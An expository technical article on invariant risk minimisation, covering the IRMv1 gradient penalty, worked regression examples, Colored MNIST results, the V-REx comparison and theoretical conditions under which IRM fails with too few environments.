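# Invariant risk minimisation and model capacity in out-of-distribution generalisation

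## What problem is invariant risk minimisation meant to solve?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies on patterns that stay the same across sources and ignores patterns that change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because models often do well on data like their training data but badly on data collected elsewhere. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, who helped devise the method, concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM worked better than ordinary training. Researchers also differ on how they expect model size to affect the result.

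### Cows on beaches

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the failure with a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell photographs of cows from those of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network fits its training photographs well but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned, roughly, to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

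The example of cows on beaches comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which shows the output of a commercial image-tagging service on three photographs. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "beach" and "seashore" and no animal.

Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect in images from camera traps, which are fixed, motion-triggered cameras. They took images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on ten of those locations. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new images from the training locations and 41.04% of images from other locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to a box around the animal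 lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at new locations rose from about 2.2 to 2.4 times the rate at training locations.

### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. For example, photographs from two countries could form two environments, with 80% of cows standing on pasture in one and 90% in the other. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that changes between environments, as the link between "green background" and "cow" does here. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, as the animal's shape probably does.

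Some work, such as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), uses "spurious" more broadly, for any statistical link that is not causal. IRM needs the narrower sense because researchers can detect a change between environments from data, provided the data still record which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually discard this information when they shuffle their examples to make the training and test sets alike, which mixes the environments together.

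For a model $f$ and an environment $e$, the risk is the expected loss,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right],$$

where $X^e$ is the input, $Y^e$ the label, and $\ell$ a loss function that measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the training environments and minimises the average loss. The target of IRM is the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, the largest risk over all possible environments:

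$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and many that nobody has sampled. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) admits that the maximum over this set is a crude choice, since one very noisy environment can dominate it. The alternative is an average weighted by the probability of each environment, but people can rarely write those probabilities down.

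Nobody can compute the OOD risk of an image classifier, so researchers report proxies for it. OOD accuracy is accuracy on data from an environment that differs from those used in training. The risk in a single test environment can never exceed the maximum across environments, so a good OOD score shows only that the model performs well under that one change. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, define a subgroup for each combination of label and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and report the highest error in any subgroup.

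ERM is still a reasonable procedure when the test photographs come from the same mixture as the training photographs, because the background is then useful evidence about the animal. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a trade-off, for regression, between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve performance as long as the distribution does not change.

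### A worked example with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues put the problem into three lines of algebra, their Example 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. Three independent Gaussian noise terms with mean zero drive the data: $N_1$ and $N_Y$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$, with variance 1. The variables then arise in this order:

$$X_1 = N_1$$
$$Y = X_1 + N_Y$$
$$X_2 = Y + N_2$$

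$X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The wider set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ allows any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and any noise variance for $Y$ up to some finite limit.

Least-squares regression needs only variances and covariances. Here $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ has variance $2\sigma^2 + 1$. The covariance is $\sigma^2$ between $X_1$ and $Y$, $2\sigma^2$ between $X_2$ and $Y$, and $\sigma^2$ between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

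Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient $\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$, whatever the environment. Regressing on $X_2$ alone gives

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + 1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}},$$

which depends on $\sigma^2$. With both inputs, the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ must satisfy the two normal equations

$$\alpha_1 \sigma^2 + \alpha_2 \sigma^2 = \sigma^2, \qquad \alpha_1 \sigma^2 + \alpha_2 (2\sigma^2 + 1) = 2\sigma^2.$$

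Subtracting the left equation from the right leaves $\alpha_2(\sigma^2 + 1) = \sigma^2$, hence

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}.$$

The table gives each value for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and then for $\sigma^2 = 20$.

| Inputs used | Coefficient on $X_1$ | Coefficient on $X_2$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 and 1 | none | 10 and 20 |
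| $X_2$ only | none | 0.952 and 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 and 0.048 | 0.909 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

(The errors in the lower two rows match the coefficients on $X_2$ because the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1.)

Only the coefficient in the first row stays the same, but that regression has by far the largest training error, so ERM does not choose it. ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments behaves as if $\sigma^2$ were 15, so it returns a coefficient of about 0.06 on $X_1$ and 0.94 on $X_2$. Its mean squared error in training is about 0.94, against 15 for the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$. In an environment where an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, the ERM predictor is off by roughly 940,000 on every example, while the error of $\hat{Y} = X_1$ does not change. Since the values of $X_2$ are unbounded, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only rule with finite OOD risk.

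Minimising the worst training risk has the same problem as minimising the average. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In Example 1, every such weighting behaves like a single $\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on $X_2$ stays above 0.9. The coefficient's change from 0.909 to 0.952 between environments is the useful clue, but a weighted average of risks has no term for that change.

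IRM has to look for predictors that are accurate as well as stable, because a model that ignores both inputs and always predicts zero is perfectly stable but useless.

In Example 1, the spurious feature predicts $Y$ better than the cause does, and more data will not change that. In the cow problem, shape predicts the label perfectly, while a green background predicts it only 80% or 90% of the time. This difference matters for model size. Arjovsky observes in his thesis that ERM with unlimited data and capacity would use shape in the cow problem, provided the training images cover the relevant range of scenes. If a real network uses grass instead, it had too little data, the model was too limited, or the test images fell outside the range of the training images. He thinks the most likely cause in large-scale systems is too little data relative to the size of the model.

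### Invariance and causation

The regression on the cause is the stable one in Example 1 because intervening on any variable other than $Y$ leaves the mechanism that produces $Y$ from its direct causes unchanged. The distribution of $Y$ given those causes therefore stays the same, whereas its distribution given its effects, or given only some of its causes, may change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this old observation into a procedure for finding causes, known as invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the inputs, the procedure tests whether the regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With a test at the 5% level, the result contains only direct causes with probability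 at least 95%, because the true set of causes passes its own test with that probability, and when it passes, the intersection cannot include anything outside it. The procedure is conservative. It may return few causes or none, and it cannot identify any from a single environment.

The guarantee assumes that no intervention acts directly on $Y$, including its noise, and Example 1 breaks that assumption. The regression on $X_1$ has error variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects the true cause. The regression on $X_2$ looks much more stable if judged by error variance alone, at 0.952 and 0.976. Testing every subset of inputs also quickly becomes impractical, since twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Moreover, none of those pixels causes the animal in the photograph to be a cow.

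IRM requires only that the average of $Y$ given the chosen features agree across environments, so the noise may vary. Instead of searching for a subset of the raw inputs, it learns a representation, a function of the input, on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. A penalty added to the training loss enforces this approximately. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. Invariance across two training environments is a much weaker condition, and showing that it extends to the other environments requires a separate argument.

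### What "capacity" means

Capacity is how rich a set of functions a model can fit, and researchers measure it in ways that do not always agree. The simplest is to count parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Experimenters often vary a single quantity, such as width, the number of units in each layer. Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of one image network from 1 to 96 and, in another experiment, the number of random features used by a linear classifier from 1 to 10,000. Another measure, weight norm, is how large the parameters are, whatever their number. A network with millions of parameters has high capacity by parameter count but may have low capacity by weight norm. The two measures are easy to confuse because gradient-based training can itself favour small weights. Arjovsky notes that in linear problems it finds the smallest-norm solution among all those with zero training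 error.

The most direct measure of a model's capacity is whether it can fit its training set. An overparameterised model has enough capacity to interpolate, which means fitting every training example with zero error, including those with noisy labels. (Arjovsky's thesis uses the cruder criterion of more parameters than examples.) Label noise means that some training labels are flipped at random, so even the best invariant predictor makes errors. Colored MNIST, the standard test for IRM, includes this noise by design. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and Arjovsky and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, so a classifier that recognises every shape correctly scores 75%. They then coloured the digits to agree with the flipped labels 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and reversed the correlation at test. The noise makes an image problem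 like the cow example resemble Example 1, where the spurious feature is the better predictor in training. A model can still reach zero training error, but only by memorising individual images.

All of these measures matter only in relation to the amount of data. A straight line has two parameters and can fit any two points exactly, but it misses most sets of three. The classical guarantees for ERM likewise require the ratio of capacity to the number of examples to shrink towards zero. When this ratio is high enough, a model can rely on a spurious correlation and memorise the exceptions. Lopez-Paz describes the trained cow classifier as doing this. It labels green images as cows and beige images as camels, and memorises the few training images that contradict the rule. If it lacked the capacity to memorise them, relying on the shortcut would produce a training error on each of those images.

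Researchers disagree about how model size should affect reliance on spurious correlations. Sagawa and colleagues' reasoning about training that gives extra weight to minority groups implies that smaller models should rely on them less, because they cannot memorise the exceptions that a shortcut gets wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that low-capacity solutions should rely on them more, because a patch of green is simpler to detect than the shape of a cow.

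## How does the IRM penalty detect a spurious correlation?

In Example 1, regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while every regression that includes $X_2$ gives coefficients that differ between them. IRM turns this into a test that a training algorithm can apply, which is whether classifiers fitted separately to each environment would be the same.

### The two-level objective

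IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (In a regression problem, "classifier" means the last step of the regression.) The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$, which applies $\Phi$ first and $w$ second. One can write Arjovsky and colleagues' objective as

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } w' \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}},$$

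where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments and $w'$ stands for any other classifier. The sum on the left is the ordinary training loss. The constraint on the right allows only those representations on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment, so that no environment would gain by retraining its own. Among the predictors that pass, IRM picks the most accurate.

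For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features. The constraint then requires $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ to be equal in all training environments, for every feature value $h$ that they share. In Example 1, $\Phi = X_1$ satisfies the constraint and $\Phi = X_2$ violates it. A representation that always outputs zero also satisfies the constraint, but minimising the training loss rules it out.

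The objective is hard to optimise directly because an algorithm has to train a classifier to its optimum in every environment each time it checks a new candidate for $\Phi$.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e).$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the training loss. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective reduces to ERM.

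Suppose $w$ is a linear least-squares regression on the features. An obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the classifier that environment $e$ would choose for itself. Example 1 shows why this fails. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, where the number $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the least-squares classifier has to undo the factor $c$, so its second coefficient is $0.909/c$. The squared distance works out as

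$$0.826\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right),$$

which is 1.65 at $c = 1$, about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$ the spurious feature is gone, $w$ is optimal and the distance is zero. The penalty thus grows without limit as the representation approaches the right answer, and drops to zero only on reaching it. Gradient descent would push $c$ the wrong way.

The trouble comes from a matrix inversion. The best linear classifier solves the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and solving them for $w$ means inverting a matrix that becomes singular as $c$ goes to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues skip the inversion and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations:

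$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

For the same representation and classifier, this equals $c^2\sigma^4$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, it is 100 at $c = 1$, 1 at $c = 0.1$ and 0 at $c = 0$, so it falls smoothly to 0 as $c$ approaches the invariant solution.

The model can still bring the penalty close to zero without becoming more invariant. If it multiplies its features by a small number $\gamma$ and divides its classifier by the same number, its predictions do not change, but $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier at the single number 1.0 and letting the representation adapt to it, so $\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself.

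It may seem odd that one fixed number can monitor invariance. For linear predictors, their Theorem 4 justifies it. Let $v$ be the predictor's coefficient vector. If the risks are convex and differentiable, $v$ splits into a linear representation and a classifier that is optimal in all environments if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left side is the slope of the risk as one scales the whole predictor up or down. To prove one direction, let $v = \Phi^\top w$. By the chain rule, an optimal $w$ makes $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$ zero, and multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition. For the other direction, take the representation with the single output $v^\top x$ and the classifier 1. The slope of the risk with respect to this classifier is $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$, and for a convex risk a slope of zero means the classifier is optimal. A scalar classifier is therefore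 as strict a test as any other linear classifier. The test is still weaker than the original constraint, which allowed classifiers of any form, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that some spurious predictors pass the scalar test but violate the original constraint.

For squared error, the slope at $w = 1$ is twice the violation of the normal equation. Since other losses have slopes too, the penalty carries over to any convex loss, including cross-entropy. This gives the practical method, IRMv1:

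$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

The dummy classifier $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output. In each environment, the penalty measures how much slightly raising or lowering $w$ would reduce the loss. When a model relies on a spurious feature, its predictions are underconfident where the correlation is strong and overconfident where it is weak, so no single value of $w$ minimises the loss in both environments.

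Networks usually train on small random batches, and squaring a slope estimated from one batch gives too large a value on average, because sampling noise adds its variance to the square. Arjovsky and colleagues instead take two independent batches $A$ and $B$ from the same environment and multiply their slopes:

$$\widehat{\mathbb{D}} = \left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(x^A_k), y^A_k)\right) \cdot \left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(x^B_k), y^B_k)\right).$$

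The errors in the two gradient estimates are independent, so the product of the estimates is right on average, although it can be negative on any one step. The sample code in "Invariant Risk Minimization" shuffles the examples, then computes one estimate from the even-numbered examples and the other from the odd-numbered ones.

### The penalty on Example 1

With two inputs, one can work out the whole penalty by hand. Let the predictor be $f = aX_1 + bX_2$. The slope of the squared error at $w = 1$ is $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. The variances and covariances of Example 1 give

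$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \sigma^2(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2) + b^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[fY] = \sigma^2(a + 2b),$$

and therefore

$$\text{slope} = 2\left(\sigma^2 q + b^2\right), \qquad q = a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b.$$

For the penalty to be zero, the slope must be zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$:

$$10q + b^2 = 0, \qquad 20q + b^2 = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $q = 0$, and then $b = 0$. With $b = 0$, the equation $q = 0$ reduces to $a^2 - a = 0$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. Only two predictors therefore have zero penalty, the useless $\hat{Y} = 0$ and the causal $\hat{Y} = X_1$. The training loss is lower for the causal predictor, whose squared error summed over the two environments is 30, compared with 60 for $\hat{Y} = 0$.

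With only one environment, the penalty could not detect a spurious correlation. The condition for zero penalty would be a single equation, satisfied by an ellipse of coefficient pairs. One of these pairs is the ordinary least-squares solution for that environment, which relies heavily on $X_2$.

The ERM solution from the pooled data, with $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$, has a slope of $+0.59$ at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $-0.59$ at $\sigma^2 = 20$. The signs differ because the error is lowest with a slightly smaller output in the low-noise environment and a slightly larger one in the high-noise environment. These adjustments are only about 1.5% down and 0.8% up, and the two squared slopes add up to only 0.69. Moving from ERM to the invariant predictor raises the summed squared error from 1.9 to 30. With $\lambda = 1$, the move would therefore lower the penalty by 0.69 but raise the error by 28.

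The table gives the predictor that minimises the full IRMv1 objective at several penalty weights.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Coefficient on $X_1$ | Coefficient on $X_2$ | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 9.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.88 |
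| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 14.24 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The spurious coefficient $b$ shrinks very slowly as the penalty weight increases, and reducing it by a factor of ten takes a weight roughly a thousand times larger. Close to the invariant solution, the gain in accuracy from using a little of $X_2$ is proportional to $b$, whereas the penalty, if $a$ adjusts accordingly, grows only with the fourth power of $b$. Raising $b$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the summed squared error from 30 to 24.5 and adds a penalty of just 0.00008 before weighting. The weight has to exceed about 68,000 before the weighted penalty is larger than this reduction in error.

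No finite penalty weight removes $X_2$ completely, so the OOD risk as Arjovsky and colleagues define it stays infinite. Even at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, an intervention that sets $X_2$ to one million makes the prediction wrong by about 26,000, though this is much better than the 940,000 under ERM. For a feature with a limited range, such as colour, a small leftover coefficient may do little harm. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for this example multiplies the training loss by 0.00001, equivalent to a penalty weight of 100,000. It also makes the environments easier to tell apart, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other.

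A large penalty weight also makes training difficult, because the penalty is not convex. Along the straight line from the ERM solution to the invariant one, the penalty rises from 0.69 to about 111 at the halfway point, then falls to zero. In this example, a curved path avoids the rise. For a similar two-variable problem, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) reports that the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often has to climb, so the starting point can affect which solution training reaches.

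### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues used Colored MNIST to test whether IRMv1 works for a neural network that has to learn its features from pixels. They built each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, flip the code with probability $p^e$, and colour the digit red for 1 and green for 0.

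The environments differ only in $p^e$, which is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 at test. Each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 390 units in its experiments on this task. Such a network has several hundred thousand parameters, many more than there are training images.

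A classifier that uses only colour averages 85% accuracy in training and scores 10% at test, while one that uses shape scores 75% in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and report the mean accuracy and standard deviation.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
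| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM learned mostly colour and scored far below chance at test. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is also slightly higher than any rule based on colour and digit class can reach, so the network must have memorised some individual images. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test. The greyscale model is an oracle, because someone who already knew that colour was the problem removed it from the images. IRM came within about six points of it using only information about which environment each image came from.

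The network trained with IRM still used colour to some extent. A model that ignored colour would score about the same in training and at test, as the greyscale model does, but IRM's score fell by 3.9 points. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the different environments were much closer together under IRM than under ERM, but they still diverged at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few examples fall there for the penalty to measure the difference.

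Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, which makes the learned rules easy to see. Labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. Trained on the two original environments, ERM outputs 0.89 when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and $-0.31$ when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$. The colour thus decides the sign. IRM outputs 0.5 or $-0.5$ according to shape alone. When the colour correlation reverses, the loss is 0.985 for ERM and 0.375 for IRM. (Always predicting zero gives 0.5.)

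The volume control works as in Example 1. With the ERM rule, the loss would be lower with an output about 7% larger in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, and with one about 8% smaller in the environment where it is right 80% of the time. The squared slopes add up to 0.0036, while switching from ERM to the invariant rule adds 0.31 to the summed training loss. The penalty weight must therefore exceed about 87 for the invariant rule to score better overall than the ERM rule.

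The original result holds up on average when other researchers repeat it, but IRM's accuracy varies widely between runs. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, rebuilt the dataset and also ran each method ten times. ERM scored 10.45% at test and IRM 62.75%, with a standard deviation of 9.59 points for IRM, nearly four times the original figure. With that much spread, a single run of IRM is weak evidence of how well a given network or setting works, which matters for any comparison between model sizes.

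### Penalising differences in risk

Later experiments often run IRM alongside a simpler method called variance risk extrapolation (V-REx). Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, drop the dummy classifier and penalise the variance of the risks themselves:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\Phi) + \beta \, \text{Var}\left(R^1(\Phi), \ldots, R^m(\Phi)\right).$$

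With $\beta = 0$, V-REx is ERM, and a large $\beta$ forces the risks towards equality. The idea is that a model that relies on a spurious feature does better where the correlation is stronger. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the ERM rule has a loss of 0.167 in one training environment and 0.269 in the other, while the invariant rule has 0.375 in both. To equalise the risks, V-REx has to make the model worse in the environment where colour works best. The method is called extrapolation because it tries to guard against larger changes of the same kind as those between the training environments.

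Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for Colored MNIST and replaced only the IRM penalty with that of V-REx. V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% at test, about the same as IRM. They also made variants of the task in which the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour also changed between the training environments. V-REx did better than IRM on every variant, and a random search over 340 settings at each level of imbalance suggests that poorly chosen settings did not explain IRM's weaker results. At the most severe levels of imbalance, no setting took IRM above chance, while 2% to 24% of settings took V-REx above it, depending on the variant.

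V-REx can penalise a causal predictor when the noise in $Y$ varies between environments. In Example 1, this noise gives the causal predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, whose risk is 1 in both. As $\beta$ grows, the V-REx solution therefore approaches this predictor, which relies entirely on the spurious feature. IRMv1 does not penalise the causal predictor, because rescaling $X_1$ would not reduce the risk in either environment, however noisy $Y$ is. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx also did poorly when the noise in $Y$ varied between environments, while IRM succeeded. Colored MNIST does not show this difference between the methods because its label noise is 25% in every environment.

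Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, describe the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties in terms of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. They interpret IRMv1 as penalising the squared change in the risk as the classifier varies. V-REx is closely related because variance also measures how far a function is from being constant. The equivalence for IRMv1 holds if the environment affects the risk only through the classifier and not through the representation. IRM is designed to achieve this condition, so the result describes a representation that is already invariant better than one still in training.

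Both methods also depend on how researchers choose the penalty weight. Krueger and colleagues note that some of the scores in their Colored MNIST comparison came from tuning on the test set, which uses information that an OOD method is supposed to do without. They also ran V-REx in DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare such methods fairly, and chose its settings using only held-out data from the training environments. On the suite's version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%, so neither penalty had a clear advantage over ordinary training. These figures are not directly comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% above because DomainBed has its own protocol. Colour predicts the label in held-out images from the training environments just as it does in the training images, so tuning on the held-out images tends to favour a penalty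 weight that is too small.

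## When does IRM fail even with unlimited data?

With unlimited data from every training environment, researchers could compute each risk and each slope exactly. If IRM still returned a predictor that relied on a spurious feature, the cause would be the objective or the environments, and changing the model's size might not help. When IRM fails in a large network, experimenters need to know whether it would have failed even with unlimited data.

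IRM can also fail because data are finite. In a sample, even an invariant feature will by chance correlate slightly differently with the label in each environment, so there may be no useful predictor that meets the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues show this for three environments in which shape predicts the label wrongly 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time instead of exactly 25%. If the constraint is enforced strictly, IRM then returns the useless predictor that always outputs zero. The failures below occur even without sampling error.

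### What the theorems guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems with many variables, their Theorem 9. The label is a linear function of some hidden invariant variables plus independent noise, and the inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and some spurious ones. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem asks for more than

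$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in "linear general position", which means roughly that each environment adds a constraint the others do not already impose. A linear predictor that is invariant across such a set is invariant across all environments. Two random halves of one dataset fail the requirement, because they have the same distribution.

The theorem can require many environments. A Colored MNIST image has 392 inputs, so a linear representation that kept 100 features would need nearly 300. Some problems need fewer environments than the theorem requires. For Example 1, where $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, it requires more than three, but two suffice. In a simulation with ten invariant and ten spurious inputs, it would require more than twelve. Arjovsky and colleagues used three, and IRM still estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all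 eight variants. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that they could not prove a nonlinear counterpart.

Kamath and colleagues need only two environments in a different setting. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities are analytic functions of the environment (very regular functions that power series describe), then almost any two environments identify all the invariant representations. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could follow a different pattern outside the range of the training environments.

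Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the assumption of linearity. They fix the distribution of the label given one block of inputs, the invariant ones, and let everything else vary between environments. For squared error, they prove that every solution of the two-level objective minimises the OOD risk under four conditions:

- Any representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
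- The training environments together cover every possible value of the invariant inputs.
- The feature space has more dimensions than the invariant inputs.
- The label has a continuous probability density given the invariant inputs.

For classification, they replace the last condition with a requirement that the invariant inputs never fully determine the label. Problems with label noise like that in Colored MNIST meet this requirement, but a cow classification problem with noise-free labels does not.

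The first condition assumes much of what one would like to prove, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found which training environments satisfy it in their setting. The third condition concerns capacity, measured by the width of the representation. A representation that is too narrow may lose invariant information. The proof covers exact solutions of the original problem over all continuous functions, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open whether IRMv1 finds such a solution.

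### Fewer environments than spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM when there are too few environments. In its model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and all features are Gaussian. The invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment, while the spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, which both depend on the environment. A fixed function mixes the features into the observed input without losing any information, and the learner has infinitely many samples.

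Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious features. If the mixing is linear and $E > d_e$, then, except in degenerate cases, every useful linear predictor that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. In this case, the optimum of the IRM objective relies on spurious features.

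For example, suppose there are two spurious features, each with variance 1, and their means (for $y = +1$) are $(1.5, 0.5)$ in the first environment and $(0.5, 1.5)$ in the second. Each feature's mean changes by 1 between environments, but their sum has mean 2 and variance 2 in both. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint. If we add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and make the two labels equally common, the accuracies are as follows.

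| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments (%) | Accuracy with the spurious means reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Sum of spurious features only | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| Both | 95.8 | 28.2 |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and linear IRM picks the last because it has the lowest training loss. A third environment with means $(1, 0)$ would fix the problem, since the sum would have mean 1 there and need a different coefficient.

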